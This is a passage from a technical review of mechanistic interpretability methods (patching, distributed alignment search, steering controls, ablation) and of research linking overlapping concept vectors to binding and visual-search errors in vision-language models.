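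Copying a whole vector copies everything in it. To transfer only what lies along v, the researcher swaps the projections:

h′ = h(x) − (h(x) · v)v + (h(x′) · v)v

If the activation in the second run is (−3, 1, 6), its projection is −1 and the patched vector is (−0.6, −0.8, 2), which keeps the third entry from the first run.

Researchers often don't know which direction to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it by training, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. DAS belongs to a line of work called causal abstraction, in which researchers write their hypothesis as a small program, for instance "find the object's place, then look up its colour", and look for parts of the activation that play the role of each variable. For a given variable, DAS searches for directions that, when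 swapped between runs, make the model answer as the program would if only that variable had changed.

Causal mediation analysis asks how much of an effect passes through one component. Swapping the two objects in the image affects the answer through many attention heads. To isolate one of them, the researcher runs the model on x but gives that head the output it had on x′:

total effect = m(x′) − m(x)

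indirect effect = m(x, with the head's output from x′) − m(x)

Here m is the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit. Suppose swapping the objects lowers m from 3 to −3, and patching one head lowers it from 3 to 1.5. The total effect is −6 and the indirect effect is −1.5, so a quarter of the effect passes through this head. The heads' shares need not add up to one, because heads can duplicate each other's computations or depend on each other's outputs.

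### Four claims of rising strength

These experiments support different claims about a piece of information, such as the location of the red square:

1. A probe can decode the information from the model's activations.
2. Changing the information changes the answer, as steering or patching can show.
3. Removing the information harms the answer, as ablation can show.
4. Correcting the supposed fault repairs items the model got wrong, and matched controls do not. This takes steering or patching on failed items.

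The first claim does not imply the second. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tested concept steering in language models. Artificially activating the individual neurons that responded most selectively to a concept made the model's text worse without shifting it towards the concept. Adding a direction spread over many neurons did shift the text towards the concept.

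When an intervention changes a model's answer, the model may be computing from a different value, or the intervention may only have pushed it towards a particular answer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) separated these possibilities in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Then they edited the internal vector at one written state and left the text alone. In the two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, against about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, which a fixed push towards one answer could not produce. A comparable test for a VLM would edit the square's location and then ask several questions about it.

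Steering can also work through a route that the model does not normally use, so the second claim does not imply the third. The third claim, even if true, does not explain the model's errors. For example, blanking out the image would harm nearly every answer, but that does not explain why the model makes mistakes when it is given the image.

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui and colleagues tested all four claims for what they call the ordering signal, the information about which object comes first, second or third along an axis. Linear probes read it almost perfectly from the visual tokens. Swapping it between images changed the answer. Removing it lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on rows of three coloured squares from 100% to 60%, where chance is 33%. They ran their patching experiments only on items the model answered correctly, so those results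 help explain its successes. To study failures, they strengthened the signal on photographs that the models had got wrong.

An intervention that works on items a model answers correctly may not work on items it gets wrong. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports text experiments on Gemma-3-4B with a steering vector built to favour correct answers. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already gave the higher probability, whether or not it was correct. On failed items that is mostly the wrong answer, so the vector could reinforce the model's mistakes.

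### Measures

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of items on which the intervention changes the answer to the intended one. Any large disturbance flips some answers, so the useful number is the intervention's flip rate minus the control's. If steering flips 30% of answers and a random vector of equal length flips 12%, the flip rate above control is 18 percentage points.

Logit gain is how much the logit of the intended answer rises, again compared with a control. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) found a condition in which steering raised the intended logit by 0.42 more than a random vector did but flipped no additional answers. In such a case, the information has some influence, but not enough to change the answer.

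Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patched runs that end in the answer the hypothesis predicts. It is most informative when rival hypotheses predict different answers. Cui and colleagues use the same name for the average probability of the predicted answer, which can be well below 100% even if that answer is always the most likely one, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from studies that count answers.

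### Controls

A random-direction control shows what a disturbance of the same size would do. In the three-entry example, steering with α = 2 along the random direction (0, 0, 1) gives (3, 4, 4). This vector is as far from h as the one steered along v, but its projection onto v is still 5.

A random vector is a weak control, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions rarely affects anything the model uses. Shih and colleagues steered a Qwen and a Llama language model with function vectors, which they built from the outputs of selected attention heads on worked examples of a task. They compared each vector's effect with a reference effect, which they got by copying the last token's activations from a run with correct examples at every remaining layer. In Qwen, the vector for the task achieved 54% of the reference effect and a random vector 18%, so the task vector would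 have passed the usual comparison with a random one. But a vector for a different task, scaled to the same length, achieved more than 60%. In Llama, only the vector for the right task had a large effect.

Controls built from meaningful directions are therefore more convincing. A wrong-axis control pushes the object up or down when the question concerns left and right. A wrong-token control adds the correct direction at a word that does not name the object. Wang and Xu used both when they tried to move an object to another quadrant of the image by changing the vector at its name. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding the correct direction at the correct word raised the flip rate 15.6 points above that of a random vector. The difference from the random vector was 2.6 points for the wrong axis and −0.8 for the wrong token. These controls show that the effect depends on both the direction and the word, which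 a random vector alone could not establish.

As with probes, researchers also need to test a direction on held-out items, meaning items they didn't use to build it. Wang and Xu divided their items into five parts, built the directions from four and tested them on the fifth, then rotated the parts until they had tested on every item.

### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention can create an activation that no real image would produce, and the model's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. This can happen even when every copied value is ordinary. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r around the origin, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r). The result, (r, r), is about 1.41r from the origin, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that this kind of patching will eventually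 leave the normal range for almost any shape of distribution. They also saw this happen in real models, both with steering along mean differences and with DAS.

Steering vectors can be far larger than any natural change. The function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. At that size they produced 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but when scaled down to the natural difference, they produced only 0.7% and 1.7%. The steering vector in Wang and Xu's VLM experiment was less oversized, with an α of 5 meaning five times the average difference between two quadrants. In a separate test of different strengths on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the flip rate was 11.9 points above control with α = 5 but only 1.1 points above with α = 1, the natural difference.

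A weak effect at natural size doesn't prove that the information is irrelevant. Both experiments changed the model at only one layer and one place in the prompt, and later layers can retrieve the original information from other tokens. Shih and colleagues also copied the natural activation itself at a single layer, with almost no effect. However, a large effect from an oversized vector doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction that way.

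Pushing activations outside their normal range is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. Grant and colleagues distinguish this from pernicious cases, in which the intervention activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen in a small network. For an input x, the network's three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2 × (second unit) + (third unit). The first unit carries x but has no effect on the output, and the second can affect the output but is always zero, so only the third passes x to the output.

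With x = 1, the hidden vector is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With x′ = 3, the vector is (3, 0, 3). A researcher patches the first vector toward the second, but only along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit. The two vectors differ by 2 in the first unit, and the projection splits this difference evenly, adding 1 to each of the first two units. The patched vector is (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for x′. The patch worked by switching on the dormant second unit, even though it appears to have found where the network stores x.

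One check is to remove the part of the direction that later layers cannot read, here the first unit, and patch along what remains. In this example, that patch has no effect because the second unit is zero in both runs. Another check is to compare the result with copying the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in a language model where patching along one direction reduced a logit difference by 46.7%, while copying the full output of the same component gave −8%, which means no reduction. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated by other means also had a larger effect than the full copy. Other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

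It isn't clear how often this happens in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted dormant pathways in four language models so that they would know which interventions relied on those pathways. Simple measures of distance from normal activations did not reliably identify those interventions, and on one of the two tasks they did worse than chance. When DAS was trained on a model with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, most of its successes on that task used those pathways. Training for the intended answer rewards any route that produces it, so learned directions need more checks than directions computed from simple averages.

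In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units outside their usual range. The main exception was a version of DAS that the researchers barred from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of this version's successes on one task depended on such units. The test does not detect pathways in which each unit stays within its usual range but the combination is unusual. All four models are text-only, so the rate in VLMs is unknown.

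### Backup mechanisms

Ablation can understate a component's role because other parts of the model may take over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer in a language model caused another to increase its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a way to estimate this compensation. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up about 0.3.

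The VLM experiments contain a similar case. When Cui and colleagues left the encoder's ordering signal intact, swapping only the visual tokens that covered the squares did not reliably change the answer. After they removed that signal, the same swap changed the answer, but only when made in the middle layers of the language model, which had evidently built its own record of the order. That record probably accounts for some of the 60% accuracy that remained in Qwen2-VL-7B, so the drop from 100% understates how much the intact model relies on its encoder.

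Ablation can also overstate a component's role because later components may get inputs they never normally receive and perform worse for that reason alone. Mean ablation reduces this risk, and ablating a random direction or an unrelated head gives a baseline for the drop in performance this causes.

### Strengths and directions chosen with the answer in hand

Steering requires choosing a layer and a strength, and this choice can determine the result. Wu and colleagues found that the effect rises with strength, peaks, and then falls as the text degrades. A failed attempt at one setting may therefore mean only that the setting was wrong. They recommend scaling the strength to the length of the activation, since the same α disturbs different models by different amounts. They also choose the layer and strength on one set of concepts and test them on another. Larger models seemed easier to steer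 with raw units and fixed settings, but not after they corrected the measurements.

Choosing the strength on the test items inflates repair rates. Cui and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 15 on photographs whose left–right or above–below relations Qwen2-VL-2B had got wrong. Choosing the best strength separately for each photograph corrected 54.5% of the failures, and using the best single strength for all of them corrected 42.6%. They then chose the strength on some of the failures and tested it on the rest:

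| Model and images | Ordering directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, photographs, left–right | 10 of 31 | 5 of 31 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, photographs, above–below | 8 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Gemma-3-4B, photographs, left–right | 9 of 41 | 7 of 41 |
| Gemma-3-4B, photographs, above–below | 6 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, What'sUp composites | 15 of 33 | 0 of 33 |
| Gemma-3-4B, What'sUp composites | 78 of 134 | 17 of 134 |

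*Held-out failures that each intervention repaired, from Cui and colleagues. The composites join two What'sUp photographs.*

On the composites, the ordering directions repaired far more failures than random ones. The paper reports the same advantage throughout, but on Gemma's left–right failures the ordering directions made nine repairs and the random ones seven, which is no real difference. For Qwen on ordinary photographs, the ordering directions repaired twice as many failures as random ones, though both numbers were small.

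Questions with two possible answers create another problem, because any intervention that flips a wrong answer makes it right. Cui and colleagues reduced this risk by asking each question twice, with the options in both orders, and requiring both answers to be correct. A fair test also includes questions the model originally got right, because an intervention that flips every answer would correct all the wrong answers but break all the right ones. When Cui and colleagues reran the full set with the signal increased by a single fixed amount, some correct answers became wrong, but only about a third as many as when they asked the model to reason step by step.

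The added direction can also reveal the correct answer to the model. If the mug is on the left and the researcher adds a "left" vector, the model may well answer "left", whatever caused its original mistake. That supports the second claim on a new set of items, but not the fourth. Cui and colleagues avoided this by adding the directions for all positions to every visual token, without using the objects' locations or the relation in question. If an experiment has to use the correct answer, a better control than a random vector is an equally strong push towards the same answer, applied somewhere the explanation doesn't identify as the cause. If that repairs as many failures, the experiment has not located the fault.

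## Overlapping concept vectors and the errors they predict

Campbell and colleagues counted feature triplets to estimate how easily a model might confuse the objects in a scene. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues looked for the same risk inside the model. They propose that a model confuses two objects when its concept vectors for them overlap, and that this overlap is a drawback of having vectors that generalise.

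In the idealised model from the first section, "red square" has an overlap of 1/2 with "red circle" and with "blue square", and 0 with "blue circle". To decide whether an image contains a red square, the model compares each object's vector with its vector for "red square". A red square scores 1. If the model adds up the scores, a red circle and a blue square together also score 1, so the model reports a red square that isn't there. If it takes only the highest score, it gets 1 when there is a red square and 1/2 when there are only the other two objects, so it answers correctly in both cases. Overlap therefore produces an error only if something also mixes the objects' vectors or adds enough noise to make 1 and 1/2 hard to tell apart.

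Savietto and colleagues suggest that the mixing happens because a VLM processes all the objects in a single pass, while people attend to them one after another. This explanation applies to models that answer in one word, as theirs did. A model that reasons in writing or points at each object can spread the processing over many passes.

### Why useful directions overlap

The residual stream of Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 3,584 dimensions, enough to give each of 36 coloured shapes its own perpendicular vector, so a lack of space does not explain the overlap. Perpendicular vectors would be much less useful, though. For example, a model that has seen only crimson objects labelled "red" might measure redness by the projection onto v(crimson). A scarlet object would then score zero if v(scarlet) were perpendicular to v(crimson), but 0.9 if their overlap were 0.9, which would let the model call it red without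 having seen a scarlet object labelled "red".

In *No Coincidence, George*, a paper mainly about human memory, Frankland, Webb and colleagues call the drawback of this ability the "curse of generalization". The title addresses the psychologist George Miller, who noticed in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind and have similar limits when they match tones or estimate the number of items in a display. Miller suspected that the similarity was a coincidence, but Frankland and colleagues argue that the limits have a common cause.

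In one of their examples, someone who knows that red berries are poisonous has reason to avoid orange ones too. Similar codes for red and orange make that inference easy, but they also make the two colours easier to confuse when there is noise. Compositional codes also overlap when objects share a feature. The codes for a red square and a red circle both include the whole code for red, however different the codes for individual colours are.

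Sharing features between objects' codes makes the objects easier to confuse. Suppose a system stores 1,024 objects, made from 32 colours and 32 shapes, in codes of 1,000 bits. If every object has its own arbitrary code, any two codes can differ in about 500 bits. If the first 500 bits stand for colour and the rest for shape, a red square and a red circle have the same first half and differ in only about 250 bits of the second, so half as many bit errors are enough to turn one into the other. Frankland and colleagues use a higher limit, the Singleton bound of K − log₂(N) + 1 for N codes of K bits, which would allow a distance of 991 bits here. Binary codes can't come close to that distance, because among so many codes the average pair can't differ in more than about half of the bits. The relative loss from sharing features is still about half.

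Confusion also becomes more likely as more items have to be kept apart at once. Frankland and colleagues argue that this is why people can store a great deal in long-term memory but handle only a few unfamiliar items at a time.

### The trade-off in a simple model

*Bound by Semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) calculates exactly the errors that overlap causes in a very simple model. The model receives two items and then a third, the probe. In the identification task, the probe is identical to one of the two items, and the model has to pick that one. In the similarity task, the probe can be anything, and the model has to pick the item closer to it. In both tasks, the model picks each item with a probability proportional to its similarity to the probe.

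In the simplest version, similarity is 1 for everything within some distance of the probe item and 0 for everything further away. Let b be the share of all possible items that lie within this distance, and assume that it is the same everywhere. In the identification task, the correct item is always in range. The other item is in range with probability b, and then the model has to guess, so the probability of a correct answer is

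p(identification) = 1 − b/2

In the similarity task, the model is certain to be right when exactly one item is in range, which has probability 2b(1 − b). Otherwise it guesses. This gives

p(similarity) = 1/2 + b − b²

With b = 0.1, the model identifies 95% of items correctly but gets only 59% of the similarity judgements right. With b = 0.5, it scores 75% on both. Raising b above 0.5 lowers both scores, so the best b for judging similarity makes identification much less accurate than it is at b = 0.1.

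With n items, the formula for identification becomes

p(identification) = (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (nb)

| Items | Identification, b = 0.1 | Identification, b = 0.5 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 86% | 47% | 25% |
| 8 | 71% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 12 | 60% | 17% | 8.3% |

*Accuracy calculated from the formula of Nurisso and colleagues.*

For large n, accuracy approaches 1/(nb), which falls at the same rate as chance. Nurisso and colleagues suggest that VLMs struggle with many objects because their learned representations have a fairly large b, which helps the models generalise.

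The result depends on the assumption that the model can't measure similarity accurately over long distances. If similarity fell exponentially with distance and the model could compare even tiny values exactly, a steep enough curve would make the model almost perfect at both tasks. This limited resolution causes the trade-off, and a real network may or may not have the same limit.

Nurisso and colleagues found signs of this trade-off in small networks. They trained a network to represent 50 items in 10 dimensions. When it had to reproduce its input, it learned vectors as close to perpendicular as the space allowed. When it had to judge distances on a circle, it learned overlapping vectors for neighbouring items. They also fine-tuned an image classifier on bird photographs, both to name the species and to judge how closely two species are related. At intermediate similarity thresholds, a heavy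 weight on relatedness improved those judgements by up to 25% and typically made identification 10% to 20% worse. In a narrow range of thresholds, however, a moderate weight improved both, so real networks don't always have to sacrifice one for the other.

The evidence for VLMs is weaker. Nurisso and colleagues showed Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B between 4 and 12 coloured squares and asked which one matched a given colour. Accuracy fell as the number of squares grew, and the formula matched the decline once they had fitted b to the data, but many other explanations also predict a decline. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the trade-off in large VLMs, which would require making a VLM better at generalising and finding that it became worse at telling items apart. Their theory also leaves out compositional codes, so it suits colours on a ring better than combinations such as red squares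 and blue circles, where the binding problem arises.

### Three ways to extract a concept vector

To measure overlap in real VLMs, Savietto and colleagues extracted concept vectors from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They used each image's 256 visual tokens as they enter the language model. Six colours and six shapes gave 36 combinations, and they compared three methods of finding a vector for each.

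An attention probe learns a single direction u and uses it twice. It gives each visual token h a weight that depends on how well the token matches u, then takes the weighted average of the matches:

weight of token t = exp(h(t) · u) / sum of exp(h(s) · u) over all tokens s

score = w × (weighted average of h(t) · u) + c

The numbers w and c are also learned. A high score means the probe detects, for example, a red square. Because the best-matching tokens get most of the weight, the probe can pick out one red square among many objects. The probes were right on 98% to 99.9% of new images, depending on the model. The concept vector is u scaled to length 1.

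A direction that classifies a concept well can differ from the direction that represents it. Suppose redness raises the first entry of a two-entry activation, while the brightness of the image raises both entries equally. Redness then lies along (1, 0), but the best probe direction is (1, −1) because it cancels the effect of brightness.

The PCA-regularised probe is meant to remove such quirks. If each of the 36 vectors is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, the six colours vary in five dimensions and the six shapes in another five. Savietto and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the ten directions along which the vectors vary most, and projected each probe vector onto them. This builds the expected structure into the method, so finding that colour and shape combine neatly in the projected vectors would be weak evidence for that structure.

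The centroid method is a variant of the recipe in the first section and trains no classifier. It averages the relevant activations over images of a single red square in 81 positions, subtracts the global mean, and again scales the result to length 1. The paper's text describes the subtraction as a projection that removes the direction of the global mean, but its formula subtracts the mean itself, and the difference affects how to read the overlaps. If the global mean is the average over all 36 combinations, subtracting it in the idealised model changes the overlap from 0.5 to 0.4 for two objects that share one feature, and from 0 to −0.2 for two that share neither. An overlap of zero between centroid vectors therefore doesn't mean that the underlying features are perpendicular.

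Savietto and colleagues used centroid vectors to predict errors. In most of their steering tests, these vectors also changed the models' answers more reliably than probe vectors did.

### A grid of shapes and a ring of colours

Among the 36 vectors, those for two objects that share a colour or a shape overlap more than those for two objects that share neither. The specific colour or shape makes little difference, but the overlaps for same-colour pairs and same-shape pairs fall into separate ranges. This pattern appears in all three models and with all three methods, and it agrees with the similarities that Haputhanthri and colleagues measured between coloured letters.

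For colour alone, Savietto and colleagues extracted centroid vectors for 100 hues spaced equally around the colour wheel of HSV, a standard colour system in which hue is an angle (red is 0°, green 120° and blue 240°). The vectors form a closed but unevenly spaced ring, in which hues that people call green lie close together and other parts are more spread out. As two hues move apart, the overlap between their vectors falls steadily up to a distance of 90°, reaches a minimum somewhere beyond that, and then rises again. If overlap causes confusion, models should mix up some distant hues more often than hues a moderate distance apart. Nothing about the colours' appearance suggests this pattern, so looking for it would be a distinctive test of the explanation.

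Savietto and colleagues attribute the unevenness to language, whose colour words group all the greens together. Another possibility is that HSV is a poor measure of colour distance, since equal steps in hue don't look equal to people and a wide range of hues around 120° looks green. The researchers measured the vectors before the language model had processed them, so language could have shaped them only through earlier training.

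To compare models, they correlated the table of pairwise similarities from one model with the corresponding table from another. The correlations were 0.93 for Qwen and InternVL, 0.94 for Qwen and Gemma, and 0.98 for InternVL and Gemma. They conclude that the geometry reflects a universal constraint. But all three models were given the same images, and any encoder whose output changes smoothly with pixel colour would produce a similar table. A comparison with the raw pixel values would show how much of the agreement comes from the images. If the geometry is almost the same in every model, it also can't explain why one model makes more errors than another.

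### Errors in visual search

Savietto and colleagues then tested whether overlap predicts errors when a model searches for an object. Each image held 2 to 40 distractors, and half of the images also contained the target. The model had to answer only yes or no to a question such as whether the image contained a purple heart. For each image, the researchers computed the overlap between the target's vector and each distractor's vector, and kept the highest value. They grouped the images into bins by this value and measured accuracy in each bin.

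| Model | Images with the target | Images without the target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.97 | −0.69 |

*Correlation between the highest overlap and accuracy, from Savietto and colleagues.*

All six correlations are negative, so each model did worse when at least one distractor had a vector close to the target's. The paper's conclusion puts the strength of the correlation with accuracy above 0.83, but Gemma's is −0.69.

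Averaging within bins also inflates the correlations, because it removes most of the variation between images. Suppose five equally large bins have evenly spaced overlaps, and accuracy falls from 95% in the lowest-overlap bin to 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. The five averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with overlap is −1. Across individual images, where each answer is either right or wrong, the correlation is only about −0.20. A straight-line fall from 95% to 94% would also give −1 over the bins. The values in the table therefore indicate that accuracy falls consistently with overlap, but not how well overlap predicts a single answer or how many errors it accounts for.

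The number of objects is another possible confound. In a random scene, each added distractor is another chance of a close match, so the highest overlap tends to rise with the number of objects. Crowded displays are also harder for other reasons, so an effect of crowding could be mistaken for an effect of overlap.

The design of the images prevents much of this. All but the smallest scenes contained four combinations of colour and shape, however many objects they had. Savietto and colleagues also set the share of distractors with one of the target's features separately from the number of objects, at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The total of 4,752 images fits a design that pairs every share with each of the seven display sizes, except 25% and 75% of two distractors, which are impossible. If they used that design, the scenes without shared features had 18 distractors on average and the others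 about 19. Such a small difference can't explain why accuracy was lower when distractors shared a feature.

The number of objects could still affect accuracy in the middle of the overlap range. Same-colour and same-shape pairs overlap to different degrees, so an image has intermediate overlap only if all its near misses are of the weaker kind. The images were built to balance the two kinds as far as possible, so this should happen mainly when there is just one near miss, as there is only in scenes with two or four distractors. The images with intermediate overlap would then be mostly small, easy scenes, which would raise their accuracy and make the decline towards the highest overlaps look steeper. Separate correlations for each display size would settle the matter, but Savietto and colleagues don't report them.

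The most serious problem is that objects with overlapping vectors also look alike. A purple star's pixels resemble a purple heart's, and people also find a target harder to spot among distractors that share its features. The overlaps of the 36 vectors fall into three separate groups, so the highest overlap in an image indicates little more than whether any distractor shares the target's colour, its shape or neither. Campbell and colleagues had already shown that shared features make scenes harder to describe. The vectors add something new only if they predict errors within a group, for instance if same-colour distractors that overlap more with the target also cause more mistakes. The best test would use pairs of objects that look alike but have vectors with little overlap, or that look different but have vectors with high overlap.

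The highest overlap also doesn't reflect how many distractors closely resemble the target. A scene with one purple star among 40 distractors can get the same value as a scene with 20 purple stars and 20 blue hearts. If attention mixes the objects, the second scene should be much harder.

Overlap explains the errors only with some additional assumptions. Close distractors made the models miss the target when it was present and report it when it was absent. A model that simply adds up matches would make only the second kind of mistake, because every close distractor pushes it towards "yes". To explain the misses, close distractors must also draw attention away from the target, as in the earlier example with 50 objects. The difference between scenes with and without the target can then become so small that the model errs in both directions. Savietto and colleagues attribute both errors to overlap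 but did not trace these steps inside the model. It is also unclear how far the result extends to the strongest closed models, which made few mistakes in Wick's search test, nearly all of them misses.

*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) provides some support from outside vision. In one experiment, it trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to translate simple commands into sequences of actions. The models varied in size and in the share of distinct commands included in their training, from 4% to 80%. Within each model, a measure of interference between feature vectors predicted which commands the model would get right, so the result can't just reflect a tendency of weaker models to have more interference. However, these models are tiny and process no images, and the experiment doesn't show that interference causes the errors it predicts.

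### Choosing the most similar colour

In the colour-similarity task, which Savietto and colleagues took from Nurisso and colleagues, the model sees 4 to 12 coloured squares labelled with letters, then a second image with one target colour. It has to give the letter of the square most similar in colour to the target. Unlike the search task, this task has a rival predictor of the model's behaviour, the distance between the hues. The question is whether the overlap of the model's concept vectors predicts that behaviour better.

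The researchers measured the model's confidence by how far the logit of the chosen letter stood above the average of the others:

logit separation = logit(chosen letter) − mean logit of the other letters

They then computed the same kind of difference for similarity to the target colour:

similarity separation = similarity(chosen colour, target) − mean similarity(other colours, target)

One predictor measured similarity by the overlap of the concept vectors, and the other used a score that fell linearly with distance in HSV hue. Each also predicted that the model would answer with the square that the predictor rated most similar to the target.

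| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, from hue distance (correlation) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Confidence, from concept vectors (correlation) | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Chosen letter, from hue distance (% correct) | 72.3 | 71.6 | 67.1 |
| Chosen letter, from concept vectors (% correct) | 74.6 | 70.9 | 69.6 |

*How well each measure predicts the models' behaviour, from Savietto and colleagues.*

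The correlations with confidence use individual trials rather than bin averages, so the 0.84 here is stronger evidence than the −0.90 in the search task. Concept vectors also predict confidence clearly better than hue distance does in all three models. Confidence evidently depends on something that the vectors capture and HSV hue does not.

HSV hue is a weak baseline, however. Equal steps in HSV don't look equal, so part of the advantage may come simply from how similar the colours look. A colour space designed to match human judgements would be a fairer comparison. The shape of the curve may also matter. Nurisso and colleagues found in the same task that the logits of wrong letters level off once a colour is far enough from the target. A straight line fits that pattern badly, while the overlap of concept vectors doesn't have to follow a straight line. Savietto and colleagues had already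 computed how overlap changes with hue distance on average. If they applied that average curve to the hue distances and the concept vectors still did better, the remaining advantage would come from the uneven spacing of the model's own colours.

Logit separation is also a loose measure of confidence. In a trial with 12 squares, the top letter might have a logit of 10.1, the runner-up 10.0 and the other ten letters 0. The model would be almost undecided between two colours, yet the logit separation would be 9.2, because the ten zeros pull down the average of the other logits. The measure reflects how far the chosen colour stands out from the whole set, so it can miss the confusion between two close candidates that the overlap explanation is about.

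An explanation of errors should predict wrong choices, but the vectors are little better than hue distance at predicting which letter the model chooses. They do 2.3 points better for Qwen, 2.5 points better for Gemma and 0.7 points worse for InternVL. Both predictors are far above chance, which is at most 25%. Each predictor misses at least a quarter of the choices. Some of these may be another kind of binding error, in which the model finds the right colour but gives the letter of a different square.

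In both tasks, Savietto and colleagues compared scenes with more and less overlap, but they did not change the overlap between two vectors and count the resulting errors. Their steering experiments replace one concept with another, which does not change the angle between the two vectors.

### Overlap and location

The theory could in principle explain errors about location. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) points out that a blue object in the upper left and one in the lower right have overlapping representations, because both representations include "blue". By the same reasoning, the representations of two different objects on the left would overlap because both include "left".

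Neither task tests this, because models only have to say whether an object is present in the search task and name a letter in the colour task. The centroid vectors for the 36 coloured shapes also contain little information about location, since averaging over 81 positions removes most of it. A model's vectors for "red square" and "blue circle" could have no overlap, and the model could still put the square on the wrong side of the circle. To extend the explanation to left and right, researchers would need to compute a vector for each place, averaged over many objects, and check whether models confuse the places whose vectors overlap most.

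## What replacing a concept vector shows about the overlap explanation

A correlation between overlap and errors matters only if the model uses the concept vectors. Savietto and colleagues tested this by replacing one concept's vector with another's inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B, then checking whether the models reported the new concept.

### Turning a red rose blue

To replace concept A with concept B, they changed every visual token h as it entered the language model:

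h′ = h − (h · v(A)) v(A) + (h · v(A)) v(B)

The formula removes the token's projection onto v(A) and adds the same amount along v(B). A token with a projection of 5 onto "red" loses 5 units of red and gains 5 of blue, while a token with a projection of zero doesn't change. The activation determines the size of the change, so no strength setting has to be tuned on the test images.

The first test used 60 photographs of single objects, ten for each of six colours. Savietto and colleagues asked the model for the object's colour and kept the photographs it got right. They then asked again while swapping the true colour for each of the other five, giving up to 300 swaps. Only the exact name of the new colour counted as correct, so "lime" did not count as green. In a separate example, Qwen described a red rose as blue, and its description stayed fluent and on topic.

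The second test used synthetic scenes of up to about 40 coloured shapes. Suppose a scene contains a red square (A) and a green circle (C), but no blue triangle (B). The model answered a yes-or-no question about whether each shape was present. The researchers also made a copy of the scene with B in A's place, and used the pair only if the model answered correctly for both scenes. After the vector swap, the model should answer as it did for the copy: no red square, a blue triangle, and still a green circle. The paper's text says all three answers must be right for the swap to count as a success, but the caption of its results table mentions only A and B.

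| Test and source of the vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours in photographs, raw probe | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 |
| Colours in photographs, PCA-regularised probe | 32.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 |
| Colours in photographs, centroid | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |
| Coloured shapes, raw probe | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Coloured shapes, PCA-regularised probe | 44.2 | 46.8 | 17.9 |
| Coloured shapes, centroid | 78.1 | 35.9 | 75.3 |
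| Shapes in photographs, centroid | 19.7 | 1.1 | 25.8 |

*Successful swaps in per cent, from Savietto and colleagues.*

The colour results are strong. The centroid vectors came from synthetic shapes in a single shade of each colour, yet they changed the reported colour of real objects under ordinary lighting at least 84.7% of the time. Savietto and colleagues report no random-direction control, but chance is unlikely to explain the results. Switching at random to one of the other five colours would produce the intended one only 20% of the time. In the test with coloured shapes, steering that simply favoured "yes" or "no" would always fail, because success requires both answers. Three random yes-or-no answers would all be right 12.5% of the time, well below even InternVL's 35.9%.

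Shapes in photographs were much harder to swap, and success varied widely with the original shape. With centroid vectors, Qwen's swaps succeeded 86% of the time when the original shape was a star and 68% when it was a heart, but only 1% to 3% when it was a square, triangle or circle. Squares and circles made up about two thirds of the photographs before the researchers removed those the model got wrong. Savietto and colleagues suggest that a round pool or a triangular road sign has little in common with the clean synthetic shapes used to derive the vectors. The swaps therefore give good evidence that the models use the colour vectors, but much weaker evidence that they use the shape vectors outside synthetic scenes.

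### Why an accurate probe can fail to steer

The raw probes for coloured shapes were almost always right on new images, but swaps along their directions almost never worked. The earlier example of redness and brightness helps explain why. In that example, brightness raised both entries, and the best probe direction was (1, −1).

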